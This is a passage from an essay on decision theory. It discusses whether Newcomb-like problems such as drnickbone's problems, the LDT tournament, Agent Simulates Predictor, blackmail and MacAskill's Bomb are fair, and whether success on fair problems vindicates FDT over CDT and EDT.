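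The second problem has ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times to find the box that agent is least likely to take, and has put $1,000,000 in it. If several boxes tie, the money goes in the one with the lowest number. Whatever probabilities Fiona uses, there is at least one box she takes with a probability of 10% or less, and the money will be in such a box. Her best plan is to pick each box with equal probability. Omega then finds a ten-way tie and fills box 1, which she takes one time in ten. Carl and Eve work this out, take box 1 and always win. With a hundred boxes, Fiona's chance would be 1%.

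These problems are different from one in which Omega scans people for TDT and leaves box B empty for those who have it. Here the rules never mention the chooser's algorithm. By Yudkowsky's 2010 definitions the first problem even seems to be action-determined, because Omega never looks at the chooser at all, and Gloria, the imaginary agent whom nobody can beat on such problems, would take both boxes. Fiona's complaint is that she faces different payoffs from everyone else:

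| Choice | Payoff for Carl or Eve | Payoff for Fiona, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Carl thinks the last figure is wrong because Box B is full whoever walks in, so Fiona would also have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Fiona thinks that if she had taken both, the simulated agent would have done so too. They disagreed in the same way about Newcomb's problem. So it seems that nobody can say whether drnickbone's problem treats agents alike without first deciding how to work out what an agent would have got, which is what the theories disagree about.

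Fiona's defenders can say that Omega could do this to anybody. That's true of the ten-box problem, but less true of the first problem, which only hurts agents who would take one box. If Omega simulates a CDT agent in the first problem, the simulated agent takes both boxes, box B is empty, and Carl, Eve and Fiona all leave with $1,000.

A theorem in provability logic, a branch of logic about what formal systems can prove, establishes the general point that no decision theory the logic can express is optimal on all fair problems. Here a problem is fair if agents who act alike always get the same prize, which is a natural way to formalize fairness. For each theory the logic can express, there is a fair problem that gives the second-best prize for the act the theory recommends in that very problem and the best prize for any other act. An agent who follows the theory never gets the best prize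 in that problem, although an agent who follows a simple rival theory does.

There is a weaker positive result for problems that are provably fair in this sense. For each one, the logical version of updateless decision theory (UDT), another forerunner of FDT, does as well as possible once somebody adds the right true axioms to the arithmetic it reasons with. But an agent with extra axioms is not quite the agent that the problem targets, so the result doesn't help the original agent much.

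Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, where they imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl and Eve might win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a matching game that uses a copy of Carl. But they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists.

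*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) attempts something like this conversion. In Diffractor's version of drnickbone's idea, the agent may take one of two boxes, and Omega has put $1,000 in whichever box an agent using the targeted theory wouldn't take. One box is shiny, which makes it worth $10 in itself. The targeted agent knows she'll never find the money, so she takes the shiny box. Everyone else takes the plain one and gets $1,000.

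Diffractor proposes to count a problem as fair only if it is "regret-free", meaning roughly that the agent wouldn't expect to do better by optimising for a false picture of the world. The shiny-box problem fails this test, because a delusion that made the targeted agent choose differently from Omega's model of her would earn her $1,000. If Omega instead predicts whoever is actually choosing, the problem passes, and everybody gets $10 or nothing. That looks like the right correction for this case, but Diffractor doesn't think it works in general, because the definition protects only one sort of agent and a problem can still single out other sorts. Defining fairness separately for each agent would solve that, but reasonable games could then count as unfair to very simple agents.

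### Ninety-nine cooperators and one defector

Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* discusses a less contrived case than those with shiny boxes or named theories, and credits it to Wei Dai, who proposed UDT. Ninety-nine agents who follow logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, enter a tournament with one CDT agent. Each agent plays one prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. Suppose that mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, that a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0, and that nobody can tell which kind of opponent they are facing.

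Each LDT agent knows that the other 98 will do whatever she does. If she cooperates, she gets 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 points. If she defects, so do they, and she gets 99. So the LDT agents cooperate. Carl defects against all of them and gets 99 × 3 = 297.

Carl's advantage depends on the LDT agents not recognising him. If they could, they would defect against him and cooperate with each other, and each of them would score 197 to Carl's 99. If they can't, then in a field of a hundred agents, an LDT agent still does better by cooperating as long as no more than 49 of them are CDT agents. Throughout that range, the CDT agents score higher than the LDT agents.

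The comparison isn't quite even, since Carl meets 99 LDT agents and each of them meets only 98 others. Arbital fixes this by having each contestant enter a separate tournament against 98 LDT agents. Carl then scores 294 and an LDT newcomer scores 196. Carl sees this as a fair test, because both newcomers face the same opponents.

Arbital gives two replies. The first introduces LDT-Prime, an agent whose algorithm is just different enough that it doesn't see its choice as correlated with the others' choices. It defects, scores as well as Carl, and still does better than he does on other Newcomblike problems. So the tournament doesn't show that CDT in particular has any merit. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the charge that LDT can lose. LDT-Prime wins because it is unusual. If all the contestants switched to LDT-Prime, their choices would be correlated again, and Carl could exploit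 them as before.

The second reply is that the test is unfair, because only the LDT newcomer faces 98 opponents who mirror her. Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill in the street. Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. An LDT agent walks past the bill. Carl picks it up and tells her that Omega has already gone and that the same $20 was there for anyone to take. From her point of view, the offers were different, because her picking up the bill would have meant that Omega had bombed the orphanage, while his picking it up didn't.

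Defenders of LDT had argued that the class of fair problems on which their agents get rich is strictly larger than the corresponding class for CDT, so nobody loses anything by switching. Arbital concedes that this general claim is false, because the $20 bill is a fair problem by CDT's standards and Carl does better on it. A population in which everyone but one person reasons alike is also easier to imagine than Omega, and Arbital grants that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic.

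### When better prediction loses money

Other problems depend on how much computing power each side has, rather than on whose algorithm somebody has copied. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game between a person and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it's very good at prediction. She writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for what's left. The agent does foresee it, and the best it can do is write 1.

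The weaker predictor gets $9 and the stronger one gets $1. If the person had been playing someone who couldn't foresee her number, writing 9 would have been risky, and they might well have ended up with $5 each. This isn't a weakness specific to UDT, since Carl would also write 1 if he could simulate her.

The game is related to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general how she reasons. The agent can simulate the predictor, so she works out what is in box B. The contents then look settled to her, and she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. She gets $1,000, while a simpler agent who takes only box B gets $1,000,000.

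It is unclear whether Newcomb's problem is fair when the predictor can only follow reasoning up to a certain complexity. The predictor fills the box based only on what it expects the agent to do, which suggests that the problem is fair. But someone who takes one box after an enormous calculation may find it empty, while someone who takes it without much thought finds a million, so the way the agent reaches her decision affects what she gets. A possible answer is to imagine a long series of rounds in which the predictor learns from the earlier ones. An agent who keeps taking one box will eventually find it full, however complicated her code is. That makes the repeated game look fair, though it's less clear what this implies about a single round.

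It's also unclear whether the agent makes a mistake. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that in two formal models of the problem, the agent doesn't know that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so she is arguably right to take both boxes. The comment still calls it worrying that she can prove that taking one box would get her nothing.

### Formal classes of fair problem

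Vladimir Slepnev has defined three formal classes of fair problem for UDT and considers them basically equivalent. All three exclude Agent Simulates Predictor.

The first class consists of game trees with one player. Some branches depend on chance and others on the player's decisions. Decision points belong to the same group if the player can't tell them apart, and she must use the same strategy at every point in a group. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's simulation is one decision point and the real choice is another, and they belong to one group. If the player takes one box with probability p at each, independently, her expected payoff is

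$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1, so she takes one box. The trees also help explain why drnickbone's problem is so awkward. In Fiona's tree the simulation is one of her own decision points. In Carl's it is just something that has already happened. Someone who wants to know whether they face the same problem has to decide whether these are one tree or two.

Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit in a game tree because a tree fixes what the player knows at each point. The tree can't represent a fact that she could discover by thinking longer.

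The second class replaces trees with programs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in December 2011, the world is a program that calls the agent as a subprogram. In Newcomb's problem it calls her twice, once to fill the boxes and once to see what she takes. Both programs may use an oracle, an imaginary device which can tell at once whether a formal system proves a given statement. The agent then works as follows:

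1. If the system proves that she won't take some action, she takes that action.
2. For each possible action, she looks for a proof that taking it leads to a particular payoff.
3. She takes the action with the highest payoff she has found.

The first step blocks useless proofs. If the system could prove that she won't take one box, it could also prove "if she takes one box, she gets nothing", because any "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true. The first step makes her do whatever the system proves she won't do, so a system that proves only truths can't prove that she won't do something. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves her with two proofs, one for $1,000,000 and one for $1,000, and she takes one box.

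If the second step fails for some action, Slepnev's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". The joke amounts to a definition of a fair problem as one where the system can prove what each action would earn. According to the discussion under the post, the approach works for fair problems, but there is no good account of even slightly unfair ones, such as Agent Simulates Predictor or a prisoner's dilemma between players who aren't alike.

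The third class uses formulas of provability logic instead of programs, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on translating between the two. Neither version can represent a predictor that runs out of computing time, because the oracle answers immediately and the logic ignores proof length. Slepnev has not found a suitable class of ordinary programs, which do have such limits, and considers the question open.

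Asymptotic decision theory does admit Agent Simulates Predictor. The theory is designed for repeated problems, and its agent has a finite list of models of the world, each of which takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent discards models that are wrong about the results of its actual behavior. Among the rest, it picks the model whose best strategy has the highest payoff, and follows that strategy. In the true model, "always take one box" earns the million, because a weak predictor can easily predict an agent with that strategy. According to Diffractor, the agent learns to take one box if it learns to use this model.

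The original proposal counted a problem as fair if all agents who select the same action get the same result. But the shiny-box problem also meets that standard, and Diffractor's reworked agent does systematically worse on it than a rule of always taking the plain box. So this definition counts Agent Simulates Predictor as fair, but it also counts as fair a problem that almost everyone finds unfair.

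### When are two algorithms the same?

Fiona's complaints about drnickbone's problems and the tournament rest on the claim that somebody else is running her algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how, in practice, a UDT agent could recognise its own algorithm if an opponent's version is written in a different programming language or has been scrambled. Even a perfect detector of copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent might match the agent's choice only 80% of the time.

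The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the problem is deeper, because there may be no correct answer to recognise. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" on both, the foreign calculator adds up the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" on the foreign one, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill sees no fact beyond the two physical processes that settles which algorithm they are "really" running. If that also applies to a predictor's simulation, whether Fiona should take one box or two depends on how its symbols are read.

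Most accounts of what makes a physical process a computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once, and MacAskill thinks this makes the problem worse. Part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. A related worry is that FDT's advice could change abruptly. If a gene-like cause of one-boxing gradually became more complicated until it worked like a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

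*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) repeats the calculator argument and adds a puzzle about a twin who is psychologically identical to Fiona until they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the twin defects. Fiona should apparently defect too. But if she defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. Fiona can reply that exact copies with the same inputs can't choose differently, so one of these cases never arises. Near copies are harder for her, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is an answer to what a similar but not identical algorithm would have done if hers had returned something else.

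The post also quotes Schwarz on a different point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Carl, too, has to imagine something impossible, that his act changes while his decision function stays the same. Schwarz answers that when Carl considers taking one box, he can imagine that his decision function returns "one box". If so, Carl has the advantage of being able to evaluate his options without knowing who else runs his algorithm.

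A commenter on the post disputes the calculator argument. The commenter argues that, under the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

Stuart Armstrong offered a more practical answer in 2026, without trying to define sameness. On his proposal, two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. A match matters only if the agent can find it, has good reason to believe in it and can gain by acting on it. The calculators match, since swapping the signs turns one into the other. Some part of the US economy may also match Fiona's brain, but nobody has proposed a plausible mapping that she could use. People already look for matches like this when they check that two programs do the same job, for example by looking for inputs on which the programs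 differ.

An agent who follows Armstrong's version of FDT starts with Carl's choice. She then looks for usable mappings, weights each by the probability that it is real, and departs from Carl's choice only if she expects to gain. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she gives probability p to a mapping between her decision and an otherwise reliable prediction. Taking one box gains her $999,000 if the mapping is real and costs her $1,000 if it isn't. She should take one box if

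$999,000 × p > $1,000 × (1 − p)

that is, if p is above 0.1%. MacAskill's sharp jump is then just the point where a mapping becomes good enough to be worth using.

This is a good answer to what Fiona should do, since she can act sensibly without a theory of when algorithms are identical, but it's less helpful for defining fairness. In drnickbone's first problem, even an agent who sees only a 1% chance that the simulation depends on her choice will take one box and earn $1,000 less than Carl. Armstrong expects agents who differ in their ability to find mappings to make different choices, and concedes that an Omega which rewards this kind of agent for picking her second-best option will defeat her. A fair problem was supposed to offer everyone the same payoffs for the same choices. If Fiona's payoffs depend on which mappings she can find, then whether the problem is fair to her also depends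 on which mappings she can find.

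## Whether success on fair problems shows that a theory is right

Even if everyone agreed on which problems are fair, we would still need an argument that doing well on them makes a decision theory correct. The usual argument is the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

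Causal theorists admit they end up poorer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis added in 1981 that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because box B was already empty when they chose. James Joyce made the point in 1999 with two characters, Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel says the $1,000 she got was the most she could have got. She envies Irene's full box but doesn't think Irene chose well. In Irene's place, she would have taken both boxes and left with $1,001,000.

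Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxers, whatever their reasons, rather than rational people, and that anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box. They also think that the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question when used against a new theory whose rationality is in dispute. The charge can explain why alphabetical choice does well in the alphabetical box problem, because alphabetical choice gives bad answers in nearly every other problem.

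That answers the charge, but it doesn't show that Rachel chose badly. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a causal theorist can accept the FDT paper's definition of a fair problem and still say that Newcomb's problem fails it, because the payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent doesn't control. An evidential theorist can read the same definition in a way that favours EDT. Schwarz sees no neutral standard by which FDT always does best.

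Elsewhere Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but only because it had better options. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this dinner unfair too, since the host responds to the guests' theories, but they deny that Newcomb's predictor does anything similar.

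### Giving everyone the same opportunities

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that the predictor does something similar. In his first example, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who leave the $1,000 behind get rich and green-eyed people who take both boxes don't, even though the green-eyed people choose better. If Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers usually have, then people with the property usually get a chance at the million and people without it usually don't. But Fiona already distinguishes forecasts based on eye colour from forecasts based on her reasoning, and the scan may be detecting her reasoning. So the comparison will mostly persuade people who already agree with Carl.

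Wells's second example is harder to dismiss, because a fair coin determines what everyone can win. Depending on the coin, a box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, but she can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. She would have no reason to pay if there were not also a light. A predictor has already forecast whether she will pay. If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a second coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

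If the predictor is perfect, Eve's expected payoffs, leaving out the $2,000 fee, are:

| What Eve has seen | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing yet | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Once Eve has seen the light, paying is good news about what's in the box, whether the light is on or off. Before looking, she can foresee that she would pay, and she would much rather not pay. So she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Carl looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever he sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Lewis had looked for a case in which two-boxers could use the taunt against one-boxers, and had concluded that there wasn't one.

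Eve's defenders can say that she loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that Carl can't bind himself either, yet Carl does better than Eve. Fiona would do the same as Carl, since her decision function affects the forecast and the light but not the coin, so the example is a problem for EDT but not for FDT.

Arif Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a problem in which his main claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that Eve does at least as well as Carl in each. He also offers a case in which Carl has the same opportunities as Eve but ends up poorer.

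Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also attacks the idea that a lack of opportunity excuses two-boxers. He compares Newcomb's problem with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced, in which someone acts of her own accord, but a hidden intervener would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do anything else. People who use these examples typically claim that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also use the opportunity defence of two-boxing. A causal theorist who rejects the claim can keep the defence.

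The phrase "the same opportunities" may be no more neutral than "fair". Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* includes a dialogue in which a one-boxer presses a two-boxer to say which comparison of riches would be fair, and the two-boxer's answers are familiar formulations of CDT. Success on one problem also proves little. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, makes this point with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT's success in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate it, because that success doesn't generalise.

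### An offer that Carl could refuse

In Newcomb's problem, Carl can say that he made the best of a bad situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents an offer where this excuse doesn't work, because he can decline it without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows all this. Whichever box he takes has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying a box gains him 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and Eve and Fiona don't buy.

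Carl buys a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to take box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to take neither. Box 1 is full unless she expected him to take it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂, and box 2's is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes has a chance of 50% or more. Carl calculates that buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid for it, he agrees with the seller that it's probably empty.

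The seller can make money even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could use $2.10 instead of $3. Carl would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but he would lose 5.5 cents on average.

The complaint of unfairness has less force here. Carl can still say that the problem isn't action-determined, since the money depends on a forecast, but he can't say that he lacked opportunities. At least one box always has $3 in it, so by his own way of comparing options he could always have made $2, and he could certainly have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that simply punishing people for following a theory can't, in general, produce this kind of voluntary loss. The problem also differs from Newcomb's in practice, because few people will ever meet a stranger who hands out millions, while anyone who can predict Carl has a reason to make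 him this offer.

People are often predictable even when it hurts them, though a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict Carl well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone with a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly. If Carl had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he could let it choose the box and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin to the box he thinks best, and a seller who saw him toss it could take the money out of both boxes.

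Carl does even worse if the seller offers to cancel the sale for a fee. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday, plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday, and on Monday asks for $0.20 to cancel. Carl expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. In Newcomb's problem he can justify wanting to bind himself early and then taking both boxes, because in between he loses his influence over the contents. Here he loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. He could avoid paying on Monday by adopting a version of CDT that sticks to the best plan, but he would still lose money on the original offer, which involves only one decision.

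A more promising repair is for Carl to consider several sets of probabilities, instead of settling on exact ones, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box would then seem likely to be empty, so he would decline the offer, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow that this would work, though they regard the offer as a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Other two-boxers have given up the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells present counterexamples to it and defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. So the offer is strong evidence against the standard version of CDT, but someone can accept that and still take both boxes.

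### Losses that Fiona accepts

Fiona also accepts losses that she could avoid. In the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it's running. Since publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

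Carl and Eve pay, because by the time they get the letter they can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Fiona refuses, so a perfect predictor would never blackmail her. Suppose instead that the blackmailer has a probability e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09% it costs $900. Fiona therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she herself is about to lose $1,000,000. (The FDT paper says that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

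Schwarz considers a version of the blackmail problem in which paying $1 would save the agent from ruin, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", because the agent has already received the threat and it no longer matters that a different sort of person probably wouldn't have. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that who does better depends on which people are compared. Among people who face a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, selfish people who refuse might do better, because fewer blackmailers would target them. But an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would get the same protection, and Schwarz would rather build an agent like that.

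In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. Defenders of FDT could call the problem unfair because his existence depends on somebody else's choice. But Fiona's payoff in the twin prisoner's dilemma also depends on somebody else's choice, and they count her result there as a success for FDT.

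The starkest loss occurs in MacAskill's Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because the simulation took Right. Had the simulation taken Left, the predictor would have put no bomb there. The predictor left a note explaining this, and has an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends that the agent take Left, even though she is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so she has no reputation to protect.

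MacAskill finds this less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. A commenter on the critique points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent's response to a bomb had no effect on the forecast, and the real agent can take Right without conflicting with FDT. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

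In that version, Fiona's defenders compare policies. Someone who would take Right almost always pays $100, while someone who would take Left almost always pays nothing but burns to death once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking Left is the better policy on average unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Bomb is also fair by any definition that counts an agent's policy as part of her behaviour. So Fiona does well on a fair problem, in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares care about, by taking Left even when she can see the bomb there.

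According to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends judging choices by the probabilities the agent had *before* observing anything. MacAskill objects that this gives silly advice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, she should choose avocado. A commenter replies that the best policy by those probabilities is to take whichever one she turns out to like. The commenter also argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that the error rate in Bomb implies many other cases in which the agent saves $100. This makes the standard coherent, but it doesn't give the agent in front of the bomb a reason to adopt it, because she won't receive any of those savings.

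### Acts, commitments and games

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are judging different things. The standard that makes an act right can differ from the procedure that would serve an agent best. Similarly, checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT judge acts, while FDT's supporters mostly ask which procedure gets the most utility, so MacAskill finds it odd to compare them as rivals. He would use CDT to judge both acts and procedures. On that view, defecting against a twin is the right act, though it may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates.

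Critics of FDT repeated this distinction in 2026, arguing that decision theory is about what it is rational to do at the time, not which dispositions are useful to have. On this distinction, FDT can be right about which dispositions are useful while CDT is right about which acts are rational. But the distinction doesn't help someone whose best disposition now leads her to do the wrong thing. Fiona doesn't have this problem, because she has no wish to switch to CDT when the blackmail letter arrives, whereas Carl would pay in advance for a way to stop himself from following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares see this stability as a merit, but a causal theorist can answer that sticking with a theory is no merit if its advice is bad.

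According to a proposal from July 2026, FDT's supporters have really been studying commitment. Everyone in the debate agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. So a person could make a general commitment now that, in any situation she meets, she will do whatever she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. She would then act much like Fiona without having to believe that taking the bomb is rational. But somebody still has to work out what the commitment covers, which brings back the question of what depends on the agent's choice. A commitment made today also can't affect forecasts made yesterday, so Carl has no causal reason to extend it to those. And it's unclear why the person should keep the commitment when she faces the bomb, since she could break it without penalty and live.

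Another proposal from the same month treats the predictor as a player in a game. Suppose that an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses money if he attacks a company that refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that would refuse loses its data only if he makes a mistake. This makes Fiona's choice look less strange, because good strategies in games often involve losing in some situations to gain in others. But MacAskill's dead predictor, unlike the extortionist, has no reason to avoid refusers. Game theorists have also long disagreed about whether a player should carry out a threat after it has failed to deter anyone, and Fiona faces that choice when she holds the blackmail letter.
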